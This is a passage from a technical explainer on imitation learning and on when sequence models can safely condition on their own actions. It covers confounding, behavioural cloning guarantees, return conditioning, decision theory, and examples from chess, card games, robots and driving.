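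The two problems can also occur together. A deluded bandit agent that pulls a losing arm 2,000 times produces a history that hardly any expert would, so confounding has caused covariate shift. Expert labels on the learner's own histories address both problems, so when DAgger succeeds, it is hard to tell which one was present.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that researchers have confused the two. De Haan and colleagues (2019) had attributed learners' over-reliance on their previous action to a causal error. Spencer and colleagues reply that the supposed confounder in those experiments, the previous state and action, was fully visible, so cloning would have learned the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failure to limited data and models that are too simple. A driver's previous action predicts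 the next one almost all the time, so such a model can get a low training error by relying on it, then fail at the few moments when the driver would have done something different. But they agree that a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data.

They then divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert exactly, and enough data drives its error to zero. In the hard regime, the model can't represent the expert, and its mistakes can lead to states that the expert never visits. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the model is imperfect but visits no state more than *C* times as often as the expert does. The table applies their bounds to an episode of 1,000 decisions, assuming *C* = 10 and an error rate of 0.1% in the hard and Goldilocks regimes.

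| Regime | Extra mistakes with cloning, at most | Extra mistakes with the remedy, at most | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | – | None needed |
| Goldilocks | 10 | 1 | A simulator, used to reweight the recordings |
| Hard | 1,000 | 1 | An expert who labels the learner's histories |

Spencer and colleagues found that common benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, a cloned HalfCheetah policy scored 4,605 and its expert 4,487. The Ant result was less convincing because the cloned policy scored 3,353 and its expert 4,186, but results on Ant varied widely between runs. Swamy and colleagues also note that cloning can match the expert on the ordinary versions of their two tasks, where everything is visible. This makes it more likely that the hidden target speed caused most of the trouble with cloning in their experiment.

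### How good can behavioural cloning be?

The exemption for compliant data would be of little use to real models if their small errors always grew over a long episode. In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that they needn't. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for a model that training selects from a finite set Π by minimizing the log loss. If the set includes the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − α,

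$$D^2(\text{model}, \text{expert}) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\alpha)}{n}.$$

Here *n* is the number of recordings, and *D* is the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that the two assign to whole sequences. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the model's expected score is at most *D* below the expert's. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recordings, for example, the loss is at most about 0.06 with 95% confidence. The length of the recordings doesn't appear in the formula, so the same guarantee covers episodes of ten steps and of ten thousand. (Similar bounds hold for infinite sets of models, such as neural networks.)

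The guarantee assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Compliant data meet this assumption if the model sees the whole history. A latent confounder, such as the prize's location, violates it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that unobserved confounders are generally present whenever the expert saw states that the imitator can't. A model that can't see those states usually can't represent the expert's policy either, however large it is.

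Rohatgi and colleagues later proved that next-item training has a further limit, even on data without confounders. If no available model matches the expert exactly, this training can multiply the smallest achievable squared distance from the expert by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Over 1,000 steps, a best possible value of 0.0001 could become roughly 0.1. Other methods can avoid this in principle, but the one they analyse takes too much computation to be practical.

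This may explain why Song and colleagues' cloned policies got worse as episodes grew from 50 to 450 steps, while Foster and colleagues had found that length made little difference in similar tasks. Song and colleagues' cloned policies received only the last three observations and couldn't reproduce the behavior of an expert that had access to the full state.

Continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, create a separate difficulty. Two deterministic policies whose forces always differ slightly are as far apart as possible in Hellinger distance, so Foster and colleagues' condition becomes unrealistic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for learners restricted to fairly simple policies, errors can then grow exponentially with episode length, even when the expert is smooth and the system is stable. If the system may be unstable, no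 method that relies on recordings alone can rule out exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes two remedies: collecting more varied demonstrations and carrying out several predicted actions before predicting again.

Interaction with the expert can also help for a reason unrelated to confounding. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, point out that an expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, in a pattern that is hard to learn. A small network may still be able to learn how much reward to expect after each action. They prove that this ability is enough if the learner can query the expert along its own rollouts. A learner with only recordings of the expert may need more data as the expert's policy becomes more complex or the number of states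 grows.

In the experiments, the new algorithm outperformed both cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. If a learner improves after practising with an expert, its earlier poor performance may have been due to too small a network, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that its original data were confounded.

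## Which hidden causes remain when the task is fully visible?

A chess position shows everything relevant under the rules, so a model that learns from recorded games has no hidden facts about the board to infer. But the position doesn't show who made the recorded moves, how strong those players were or what they were trying to do. Some were masters, some were beginners, and some may have been losing on purpose.

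A model can often infer these hidden causes from its own moves without harm. Suppose half of the recorded players find the right move 90% of the time, the other half find it 50% of the time, and the world's responses depend only on the moves. If the model samples a wrong move, conditioning on it raises the probability that the model is imitating a weak player from 50% to 83%, and its play gets worse. But, as with British and American spelling, the same inference keeps its behaviour consistent. A conditioning model gets ten moves in a row right 17% of the time, the same as a player picked at random from the recordings, while an intervening model does so only 3% of the time.

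Aims work in the same way. If half of the recorded drivers turn left at a fork to reach the coast and half turn right for the hills, a model that has turned left should carry on to the coast. But if a passenger wanted to go to the hills and the model couldn't tell, that aim would be a latent confounder, because it would also determine the passenger's reaction. Another problem arises when a model judges actions by their recorded results, because those results also depended on what the recorded people did next.

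### Moves judged by other players' results

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random. A quarter of all games start with a heart and win, while only an eighth consist of three diamonds. Among the winners, hearts therefore came first two times in three:

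$$P(\text{heart first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/8} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

People often get good play from a model of mixed players by conditioning it on winning. For example, they start each recording with a token for the result and set that token to "win" when the model plays. In the card game, such a model opens with a heart two times in three. If it opens with a diamond, it always follows with two more, because every winner who opened with a diamond did so. Opening with a diamond would therefore guarantee this model a win, but it still gives that opening a low probability, which would suit players who were likely to make a mistake later.

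Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The agent chooses as if a less competent player will make its later moves, so it avoids strategies that need several good moves in a row. Random play is compliant data, and the model has no false beliefs about the cards, but it wrongly predicts its own future behaviour.

Their formal definition starts from a policy π, which gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. Let G(π) be the policy that results from conditioning π on a win. The incoherence of π is then the total difference between the two policies:

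$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\big), \qquad \mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = P_\pi(a \mid s, \text{win}).$$

The remedy is to let the conditioned model play, keep the games it wins, train on them and repeat. By Bayes' rule, each round multiplies the probability of an action by the chance of winning after it, then rescales. In the card game, this gives the following results:

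| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model conditioned on winning | 33% | 67% |
| After 1 round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After 2 rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After 3 rounds | 80% | 90% |
| After 4 rounds | 89% | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges to an optimal policy and that its incoherence goes to zero. The theorem covers games of fixed length with visible states and a win or a loss at the end, and the original players must give every action some probability. The model learns to play well from the last move backwards. Once it reliably finishes well, the games it wins show how good an earlier move is for a player who finishes well. Convergence can be slow when two actions are nearly equal. If one wins 50% of the time and the other 49%, a model that starts by choosing each equally often needs about 230 rounds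 to choose the better one 99% of the time.

A policy can have low incoherence without playing well. One that nearly always opened with a heart would have almost no incoherence at the first move but would win only about half of its games. Keeping only successful rollouts is also risky when part of the world is hidden, because it can make the data noncompliant.

One experiment tested retraining on noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games. It then played 10,000 games conditioned on winning, trained on those games, and repeated the process. The scores below are averages over four repetitions, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

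| Model | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned on winning | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Conditioned, after 1 round of retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Conditioned, after 2 rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Retraining clearly improved play, although nearly all of the gain came in the first round. It is less clear that retraining did so by reducing incoherence. The divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned models when moving first fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory guarantees a decrease only in the limit. Training on better games would presumably help any imitator, and the unconditioned model's score when moving first also rose, from 0.57 to 0.77.

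### Asking a model for a result

Conditioning on winning is a special case of conditioning on the return, which is the total reward in an episode. A Decision Transformer, a design from 2021, receives the return of each recording as an extra input and learns to predict the actions that went with it. To use the model, a designer enters a high return, and the model predicts the actions that would accompany it.

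Ortega and colleagues object that choosing a goal is itself an action, and that conditioning on it gives false information about the latent variable. This can happen even with otherwise harmless data. If the people in the prize-or-frog recordings opened boxes at random, a model can safely condition on its own choice until the designer asks for a prize. That request has the same effect as discarding every recording that ends with a frog, so the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it samples. The outcome, prize or frog, is a collider because it depends on both the choice and the prize's location, and conditioning on it links the two.

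A false belief of this kind can also make the agent choose badly. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One returns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the other always returns 10. A model conditioned on a return of 100 always takes the first action, because only that action ever returned 100 in its training data. It therefore averages a return of 1, when the second action would have given it 10.

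The general formula appears in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which extends return conditioning to several targets at once. For a target return *R* that takes separate values, it reads

$$P(a \mid s, R) = P(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}.$$

The fraction favours actions that were often followed by exactly the requested return, whatever happened the rest of the time. If the designer had asked for 10 in the example above, the model would have taken the safe action and received 10. But the designer would have had to know that 10 was the best return the model could reliably get.

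Return conditioning is safe when actions fully determine results. If the recordings include a way to reach the target from the current state, every action the model might sample leaves the target reachable, and the model continues with actions that lead to it. Return conditioning fails in the card game because a coin toss follows a heart. If a heart always gave a return of exactly 1/2, no game that began with a heart would have a return of 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 would play a diamond first and win.

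According to Yang and colleagues' summary of *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022), the environment has to be nearly deterministic for the method to have guarantees of optimality comparable to those of other methods that learn from recordings.

How close to deterministic the environment must be depends on how often the recorded players reach the target by a reliable route. Suppose one player in ten takes a road that always gets there, and the rest take a shortcut that works by a fluke one time in 1,000. Fewer than 1% of the successful recordings then show the shortcut, so a model asked for success will nearly always take the road. If the environment is just as random but only one player in 10,000 takes the road, flukes make up about 91% of the successes, and the model will usually take the shortcut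 and fail.

Facts the agent can't see also count as randomness here. For example, the result of opening a box is random to an agent that doesn't know where the prize is, even though someone who does know could predict it with certainty.

Yang and colleagues' remedy replaces the return with a learned variable *z* that summarizes the rest of the episode. Training allows *z* to describe the actions to come but forbids it to carry any information about luck. Given the history and the current action, *z* must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next state:

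$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0.$$

To choose an action, the system samples many values of *z*, estimates the average return for each and acts on the best. In the example, one value might stand for the gamble, with an average of 1, and another for the safe action, with an average of 10. Earlier methods limited the total information in such a variable. Yang and colleagues argue that this can't work well, because a strict limit also removes useful information about actions and a loose one leaves in information about luck. They prove that a model that meets their constraints gets the results it is conditioned on. In environments with a lot of randomness, their method did much better than the Decision Transformer.

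This guarantee, like the one for behavioural cloning, doesn't cover latent confounders. The recordings of an informed expert in the prize-or-frog problem pass both tests, since a prize follows every action and *z* adds no information about the outcome. The system would still estimate that either box yields a prize every time.

### When an agent's action is real evidence

So far, whenever intervening and conditioning gave different forecasts of the world, intervening has been the correct way for an agent to update on its own actions. That changes if something influences both the agent's action and the events it is predicting. Suppose thousands of cars run the same navigation model, and in one of them the model picks the coast road. If a quirk of the shared model caused that choice, many other cars are probably taking the coast road too, so the model should predict traffic there. Intervening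 would discard this information.

The correct posterior therefore has a factor for how the agent itself chooses. Let φ stand for whatever shapes the agent's choices and may also be present elsewhere, such as the parameters of a shared model. With θ for the other latent facts,

$$P(\theta, \varphi \mid h, a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta, \varphi \mid h) \times P_{\text{agent}}(a \mid h, \varphi) \times P(o \mid h, a, \theta, \varphi).$$

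An agent deludes itself when it uses the expert's probability, $P(a \mid h, \theta)$, in place of the middle factor. If the agent already knows φ, or if φ affects nothing else that matters, the middle factor doesn't affect forecasts. The agent is then correct to treat its action as an intervention, but otherwise the action is evidence.

The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's move as fixed will defect, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its own move as evidence expects the copy to match it, so it will cooperate to get 2 instead of 1.

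With these payoffs, conditioning favours cooperation if the copy makes the same move more than 75% of the time. Suppose both copies sample independently from a shared policy that cooperates either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the two rates equally likely. After cooperating, it should assign an 82% probability to its copy cooperating too, which is above the 75% threshold.

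*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that reason this way. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy as well as its environment. The agent updates on both its actions and its observations, then picks the action with the best expected consequences, conditional on taking that action.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for conditioning mainly on the grounds that an agent's decision is part of the universe it is predicting. Intervening suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. When the agent's own deliberation belongs to the system, they argue, no outside force sets the action, and pretending that one does leads to worse predictions of similar agents. Conditioning is also more practical, they add, because current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support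 interventions.

The mutual information between policy and environment under the agent's prior measures how closely the agent and its environment are connected. If the prior treats the two as independent, an agent that conditions on its own actions behaves exactly like one that doesn't learn about its environment from them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the two are never independent under a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe in which several agents share code has a shorter description than one in which each agent has its own.

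This is compatible with the case against conditioning because the two agents start from different hypotheses. A model that has learned only from experts treats every action in its history as an informed expert's choice, which is wrong once the model itself acts. Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent gives some probability to the true universe, including the true origin of its own actions. Under that assumption, its predictions converge to the correct ones. To satisfy it, a real sequence model would need training data in which it or a similar model had chosen the actions.

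Correct predictions of what will happen don't guarantee correct beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. An agent might believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign of living in a universe with low rewards. It then never does so, and never finds out that the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. They suggest deliberate exploration as a remedy but warn that it can be dangerous. The theory is also far from practice, because its ideal agents are impossible to compute and must all share one source of predictions. The paper leaves open how much of the benefit would survive in a neural network.

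### Is it better to condition or to intervene when deciding?

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, and causal decision theory recommends the one with the best effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, adapt both to agents that act repeatedly. For a hidden state *s*, the forecasts of the next observation are

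$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid h, a)\,P(o \mid s, h, a), \qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(o \mid s, h, a).$$

Unlike the intervening agent of Ortega and colleagues, the causal agent here intervenes only on the action it is considering. After acting, it treats that action as ordinary evidence. It could therefore still get stuck on the wrong slot machine if it used a model of an expert gambler's play. In Everitt and colleagues' setting, treating past actions as evidence is justified because the hidden state is supposed to contain real information about the agent.

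Newcomb's problem is the usual argument for the evidential side. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Evidential agents take only the opaque box and usually get $1 million. Causal agents take both, since the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

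Causal agents do better in the toxoplasmosis problem. In an imaginary world, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and can't cause infection, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because doing so would be evidence of infection, and it loses the pleasure without becoming any healthier.

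In a longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. One kind of evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. Since it plans not to pet any kitten it meets, it concludes that it is probably healthy and skips the doctor. An evidential agent that treats only its next action as evidence goes to the doctor, and so does the causal agent. Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much the agent gains, and conclude that neither is satisfactory in general.

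### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sensible evidential agent would pet the kitten after all. His argument became known as the tickle defence, after the "tickle", or urge, through which a hidden cause might influence a choice. If the parasite affects the decision only by creating an urge to pet kittens, an agent that notices the urge already has evidence that it may be infected, and petting the kitten gives it no further evidence.

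Suppose 20% of people have the parasite. Of those, 80% feel the urge to pet the kitten, as do 20% of everyone else. People with the urge pet the kitten 90% of the time, and people without it 30% of the time. For an observer who can't see urges, petting raises the probability of infection from 0.20 to 0.32. For someone who feels the urge, the probability is 0.5 before deciding, and it stays the same whether or not they pet the kitten. For the same reason, it is safe to condition on a prescription when the history includes the test result it was based on. In a still simpler case, where the agent is certain of the hidden state, Everitt and colleagues' formulas imply that an evidential agent that updates on its next action makes the same forecasts as a causal one.

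The defence depends on how well an agent can observe what influences its decisions. People often misjudge their own motives, and a parasite might influence a decision without causing any noticeable urge. An agent that is still deliberating also can't know everything that will determine its choice.

Knowing its own policy can lead an evidential agent to defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the two copies sample their moves independently and the agent already knows that their shared policy cooperates 90% of the time, its own move gives it no further evidence about its copy's move. It then prefers to defect, as a causal agent does. Eells argued for the corresponding conclusion in Newcomb's problem, that evidential agents, too, should take both boxes. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate because they remain uncertain about their own policies, an advantage that the defence would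 remove.

For a sequence model, the counterpart of the urge is a record of how each action came about, including who chose it and with what probabilities. If the model had such a record and had learned to use it, its predictions would reflect the fact that the prize's location played no part in its own choice of a box. Ordinary recordings of experts don't include this information.

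## Do games, robots and driving meet the conditions?

Without such a record, a developer has to judge from the domain whether a model can safely condition on its own actions. The developer can ask what the expert knew that the history omits, whether that knowledge is also relevant to what the model will observe, and how soon observations will reveal it. The last question matters only if the expert had such knowledge and it is relevant to later observations.

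### Chess

Chess comes close to the ideal case because both players see the whole board and the rules determine the effect of every move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to play without searching through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million games played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. A model with 270 million parameters learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. It plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score.

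The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games where programs would keep playing, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. None of these explanations involves a false belief about something hidden.

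Records of human games are slightly less safe, because players may know things about their opponents. Suppose half of all opponents are weak, and players set a certain trap for 60% of weak opponents and 10% of strong ones. The trap catches half of the weak opponents and 5% of the strong ones. A model that learned from these games without seeing the opponents' ratings, and then sampled the trap as its own move, would predict that it works 44% of the time, when the true rate is about 28%. Stockfish's estimates avoid this problem because they cover every legal move, however bad, and don't depend on anyone's reasons for moving.

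Ruoss and colleagues' model reads only the current position, so its own earlier moves reach it only through their effects on the board. Players can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the model can't see earlier positions and so can't detect this. Although earlier positions can affect the result, they aren't a latent confounder, because Stockfish assessed each position separately and they had no influence on the labels. As a workaround, the researchers' software checks whether a move would cause a third repetition and, if so, sets that move's estimated chance of winning to 50%.

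The missing history also causes trouble in overwhelmingly winning positions, where many moves have an estimated chance near 100%. Without a record of its earlier moves, the model may alternate between different ways of winning and make no progress. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the software used Stockfish to select one of them, so the rating partly reflects outside help in won games. Conditioning on its own moves could have helped the model keep to one plan, much as it helps a language model keep to British or American spelling.

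Weak play in chess can have causes other than self-delusion, and later work gives some idea of how much they matter. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trained a model to predict both the next move and future play. The model was rated 653 points higher than a transformer that predicted only the next move.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started from Chessformer, a strong network that imitates an engine's search without searching itself. They point out that its training games came from a player that searched, while the network's own play leads to different positions, which is ordinary covariate shift. The search's ranking of moves is also only a rough guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search.

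Training the network further on games against itself addresses both problems, but its rating rose by only about 17 points from 2374. The cost of covariate shift may therefore be small here, although 2,000 training steps may not have been enough to remove it. (Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling such networks grandmasters, because the ratings come from fast online games and contests between programs.)

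### Card games

In a card game with private hands, safety depends on which cards the recorded expert could see. Ortega and colleagues give a card player who sees the opponents' hands as an example of an expert with full information. Suppose this player calls a bet 90% of the time when holding the better hand and 10% of the time otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely. A model that imitates the player without access to the opponent's hand calls half the time. If it treats its own call as evidence, it then assigns a probability of 0.9 to winning, although the true chance is still 0.5.

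An honest poker expert sees only their own cards, the public cards and the bets. If the model's history contains all of these, its own call adds no information about the opponent's hand. That hand helps determine who wins, but it influenced the expert only through the opponent's bets, which are already in the history. Those bets are still evidence about the hand, because the opponent knew their own cards when betting.

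The source of the recordings therefore matters more than the game. Building a training set with a program that sees every hand, perhaps because it plays better, creates a confounder that honest play wouldn't have. Observations offer little protection because the opponent's cards may appear only after all the betting, or not at all if someone folds. Meanwhile, each further call the model makes in the same hand adds to the false evidence. The next deal brings new cards, so neither the error nor anything the model has learned about the hidden hand carries over.

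### Simulated control and the copycat problem

In standard simulated robot tasks, the learner usually sees the robot's full state, including the position and speed of every joint. The expert knew nothing more, so the learner can safely condition on its own actions. Cloning's success on the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Ant is therefore poor evidence that it would work for a robot whose expert knew more than the learner.

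In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues hid part of that state from the imitator by removing velocities and external forces from its observations in six simulated tasks. The expert still had them. Velocity is a latent variable that affects both the expert's action and the robot's next position. But two consecutive positions largely reveal it, so an imitator that reads two frames should lose little by conditioning.

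In practice, such imitators did much worse than the experts. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the average reward was 363 with one frame and 592 with two, while the expert averaged 2,428. On Hopper, which has one leg, the second frame raised the average only from 275 to 293, while the expert averaged 1,780. Wen and colleagues blame the copycat problem, in which a model learns to predict the expert's next action by repeating the previous one.

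Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes for the first 50 and accelerates for the rest. A model that copies the driver's previous action is right in every frame except the one where the light turns green. Its training error is therefore very low, but on the road it would never start moving. They expect this failure when an expert's consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the model can recover the previous action from its history. The history doesn't need to list past actions, because two camera images can show whether the car was moving.

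To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. If an imitator repeats itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. The imitator's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks, with a prediction error about a third of the expert's on HalfCheetah and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid.

Copying looks just like latching, but it can happen without a false inference about anything hidden. The camera shows the traffic light, so a model that had learned the driver's behaviour perfectly would set off when the light turned green. The copycat model keeps braking because training did little to make it use the light. Unlike self-delusion, this problem should disappear with enough varied data and a sufficiently flexible model.

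As a remedy, Wen and colleagues train a second network to guess the previous action from the imitator's internal representation and the next action. The imitator learns to make this guess difficult, which removes from its representation any information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. Combined with a general limit on the information in the representation, this raised the reward from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d and from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper.

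The method also made the imitator worse at predicting the expert's actions. On Hopper, a version without the general limit had more than ten times the original error on held-out expert actions but earned more than twice the reward. A developer who chose between the two by how well they predicted recordings would have picked the worse agent. Swamy and colleagues object that methods like this, which use only recordings, lack strong guarantees, and that their success in simulation may not transfer to real problems.

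### Robots that handle objects

Developers of real robots have often avoided the problem by leaving the history out of the model's input. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier papers in which behavior cloning with a history did worse than cloning from a single observation. In November 2026, *MomentMem* reported that most vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, still use only the current observation or a short stretch of recent ones.

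A robot without a memory can't be misled by a list of its own actions, but it also can't count them. In *BPP* (2026), Mark, Liang and colleagues tested policies on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, including searching six drawers for a key and putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. Policies that saw only the current images would open and close the same drawer repeatedly, or press the "finished" button after one handful. Adding a plain history didn't help on average:

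| Task | Current images only | Plain history | Also predicts past actions | Selected key moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

Copying only partly explains these failures. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne, Tang and colleagues repeated the predictability test with two kinds of policy. Older regression policies, which output a single best action, were more repetitive than the experts. Diffusion policies, which start with a random series of actions and gradually remove the noise, had the opposite fault, because their actions depended 10 to 100 times less on previous actions than the experts' did.

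Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to predict past actions along with future ones, the method in the fourth column of the table. In their own four real-world tasks, these policies succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without a history. Policies given a history but not trained to predict past actions almost never succeeded in three of the tasks.

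In some simulated tasks, the policy also proposed several plans and carried out the one that best matched the actions it had already taken. This improved success by about 5%. If conditioning on its own actions had been giving the robot false beliefs, matching its plans more closely to those actions should have reduced its success. Here, the robot's past actions mostly carried useful information about how far it had got in the task and which approach it had chosen.

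Mark and colleagues attribute the trouble with plain histories to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain only a few of them. To test this, they also trained a simulated password-entering robot to report how many buttons it had already pressed. The policy's counts became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. It had apparently learned to count from details that were present only when an expert was pressing the buttons.

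Adding more data is another test, because extra demonstrations of the same kind can improve coverage but can't remove a latent confounder. In the mug task, more demonstrations at first made the policy with a plain history worse, but with enough of them it matched Mark and colleagues' method. That supports their explanation, though only for one task. *Workspace Models* (2026) found that success fell as a task required a longer memory, and that it seemed to level off even as demonstrations increased. Hidden information could cause this, but so could a limit on what the model can learn.

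The answers to the three questions are mixed for this kind of robot. Most of what the human operators needed to remember was also in the robot's earlier camera images. Several operators with different strategies gave demonstrations, but a preference for one strategy affects only the actions, so inferring it does no harm. But an operator may know things the cameras don't show. If the operators had known which drawer held the key, they would have gone straight to it, and the model would predict that any drawer it opened held the key. Seeing an empty drawer would correct that prediction at once, but the recordings wouldn't show what to do next, because no operator would have opened an empty drawer.

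Grasping is a more likely source of self-delusion. In the marshmallow task, the policy with a plain history sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and moved as if dropping something into it. Suppose 70% of grasps succeed, and an operator who knows the result lifts the gripper 95% of the time after a success and 5% of the time after a failure. A robot that lifts the gripper without knowing the result, and treats the lift as evidence, will raise its confidence in the grasp from 70% to 98%. A camera showing an empty gripper would have to be right at least 95% of the time to cancel that false evidence. But the robot in the marshmallow task also had cameras on its wrists, so it may have had good evidence and failed to use it. Mark and colleagues interpret the behaviour as overfitting, in which the policy replayed training sequences regardless of what the cameras showed.

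One method has a separate vision-language model look for key moments, such as marshmallows landing in the bowl, and gives the policy only those images and the current ones. The policy then relies on evidence of what happened rather than on its own movements, which look the same whether a grasp succeeds or fails. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) instead uses the robot's past actions as a sign of progress, which is reasonable as long as the actions had their usual effects.

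*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives the model ordinary video of the past. Masking one completed pick-and-place from the video lowered the model's count by exactly one, so it was counting events it had seen. The model succeeded in 58.3% of trials on one real task and 70% on another, both of which removed the decisive evidence before the robot had to act. Long histories are usable, and past failures with them don't show that conditioning is unsafe for robots in general.

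### Driving

Self-driving cars are a worse case because many learn by imitating experts that have far more information than the cars do. Researchers often train them in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recordings of an expert program with access to the simulator's full state. The program receives the exact speed of every vehicle and can react to a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

The pedestrian affects both the expert's braking and what happens next, and may come into view only when it is too late to stop. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden in 2% of such situations, and the expert brakes in 95% of those and in 3% of the others. If the model samples "don't brake" and conditions on that action, it treats the car's own failure to brake as evidence that the road is clear, and the probability of a pedestrian falls from 2% to about 0.1%. If it samples "brake", the probability rises to 39%, and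 the car will probably keep braking for no reason.

In *LEAD* (2025), Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues measured how much the expert's advantages hurt the learner's driving. They changed the expert so that it reacted only to road users and traffic lights within the learner's camera view, allowing for darkness and weather. The new expert also braked for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on precise collision predictions. It slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left wider margins when turning across traffic. They then trained the same model on the same amount of data from each expert.

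The main measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on 36 routes of about 2 km, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on 220 routes of about 150 metres. The experts drove equally well, scoring 73 on the long routes and about 97 on the short ones, so the student improved without a better driver to learn from.

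This is good evidence that an expert's extra knowledge can harm a learner, but it doesn't show that self-delusion causes the harm. A model that lacks the information an expert uses to decide when to brake will brake at the wrong times even if it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence. The new expert was also more cautious, and mistakes in imitating it may be less dangerous because it drove more slowly and left wider margins.

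Nguyen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in navigation. The expert followed a detailed route, while the learner received only one target point at a time. When that point lay in the next lane, the learner steered towards it regardless of traffic. The team changed how the learner processed target points and also gave it the previous and next points, which raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3.

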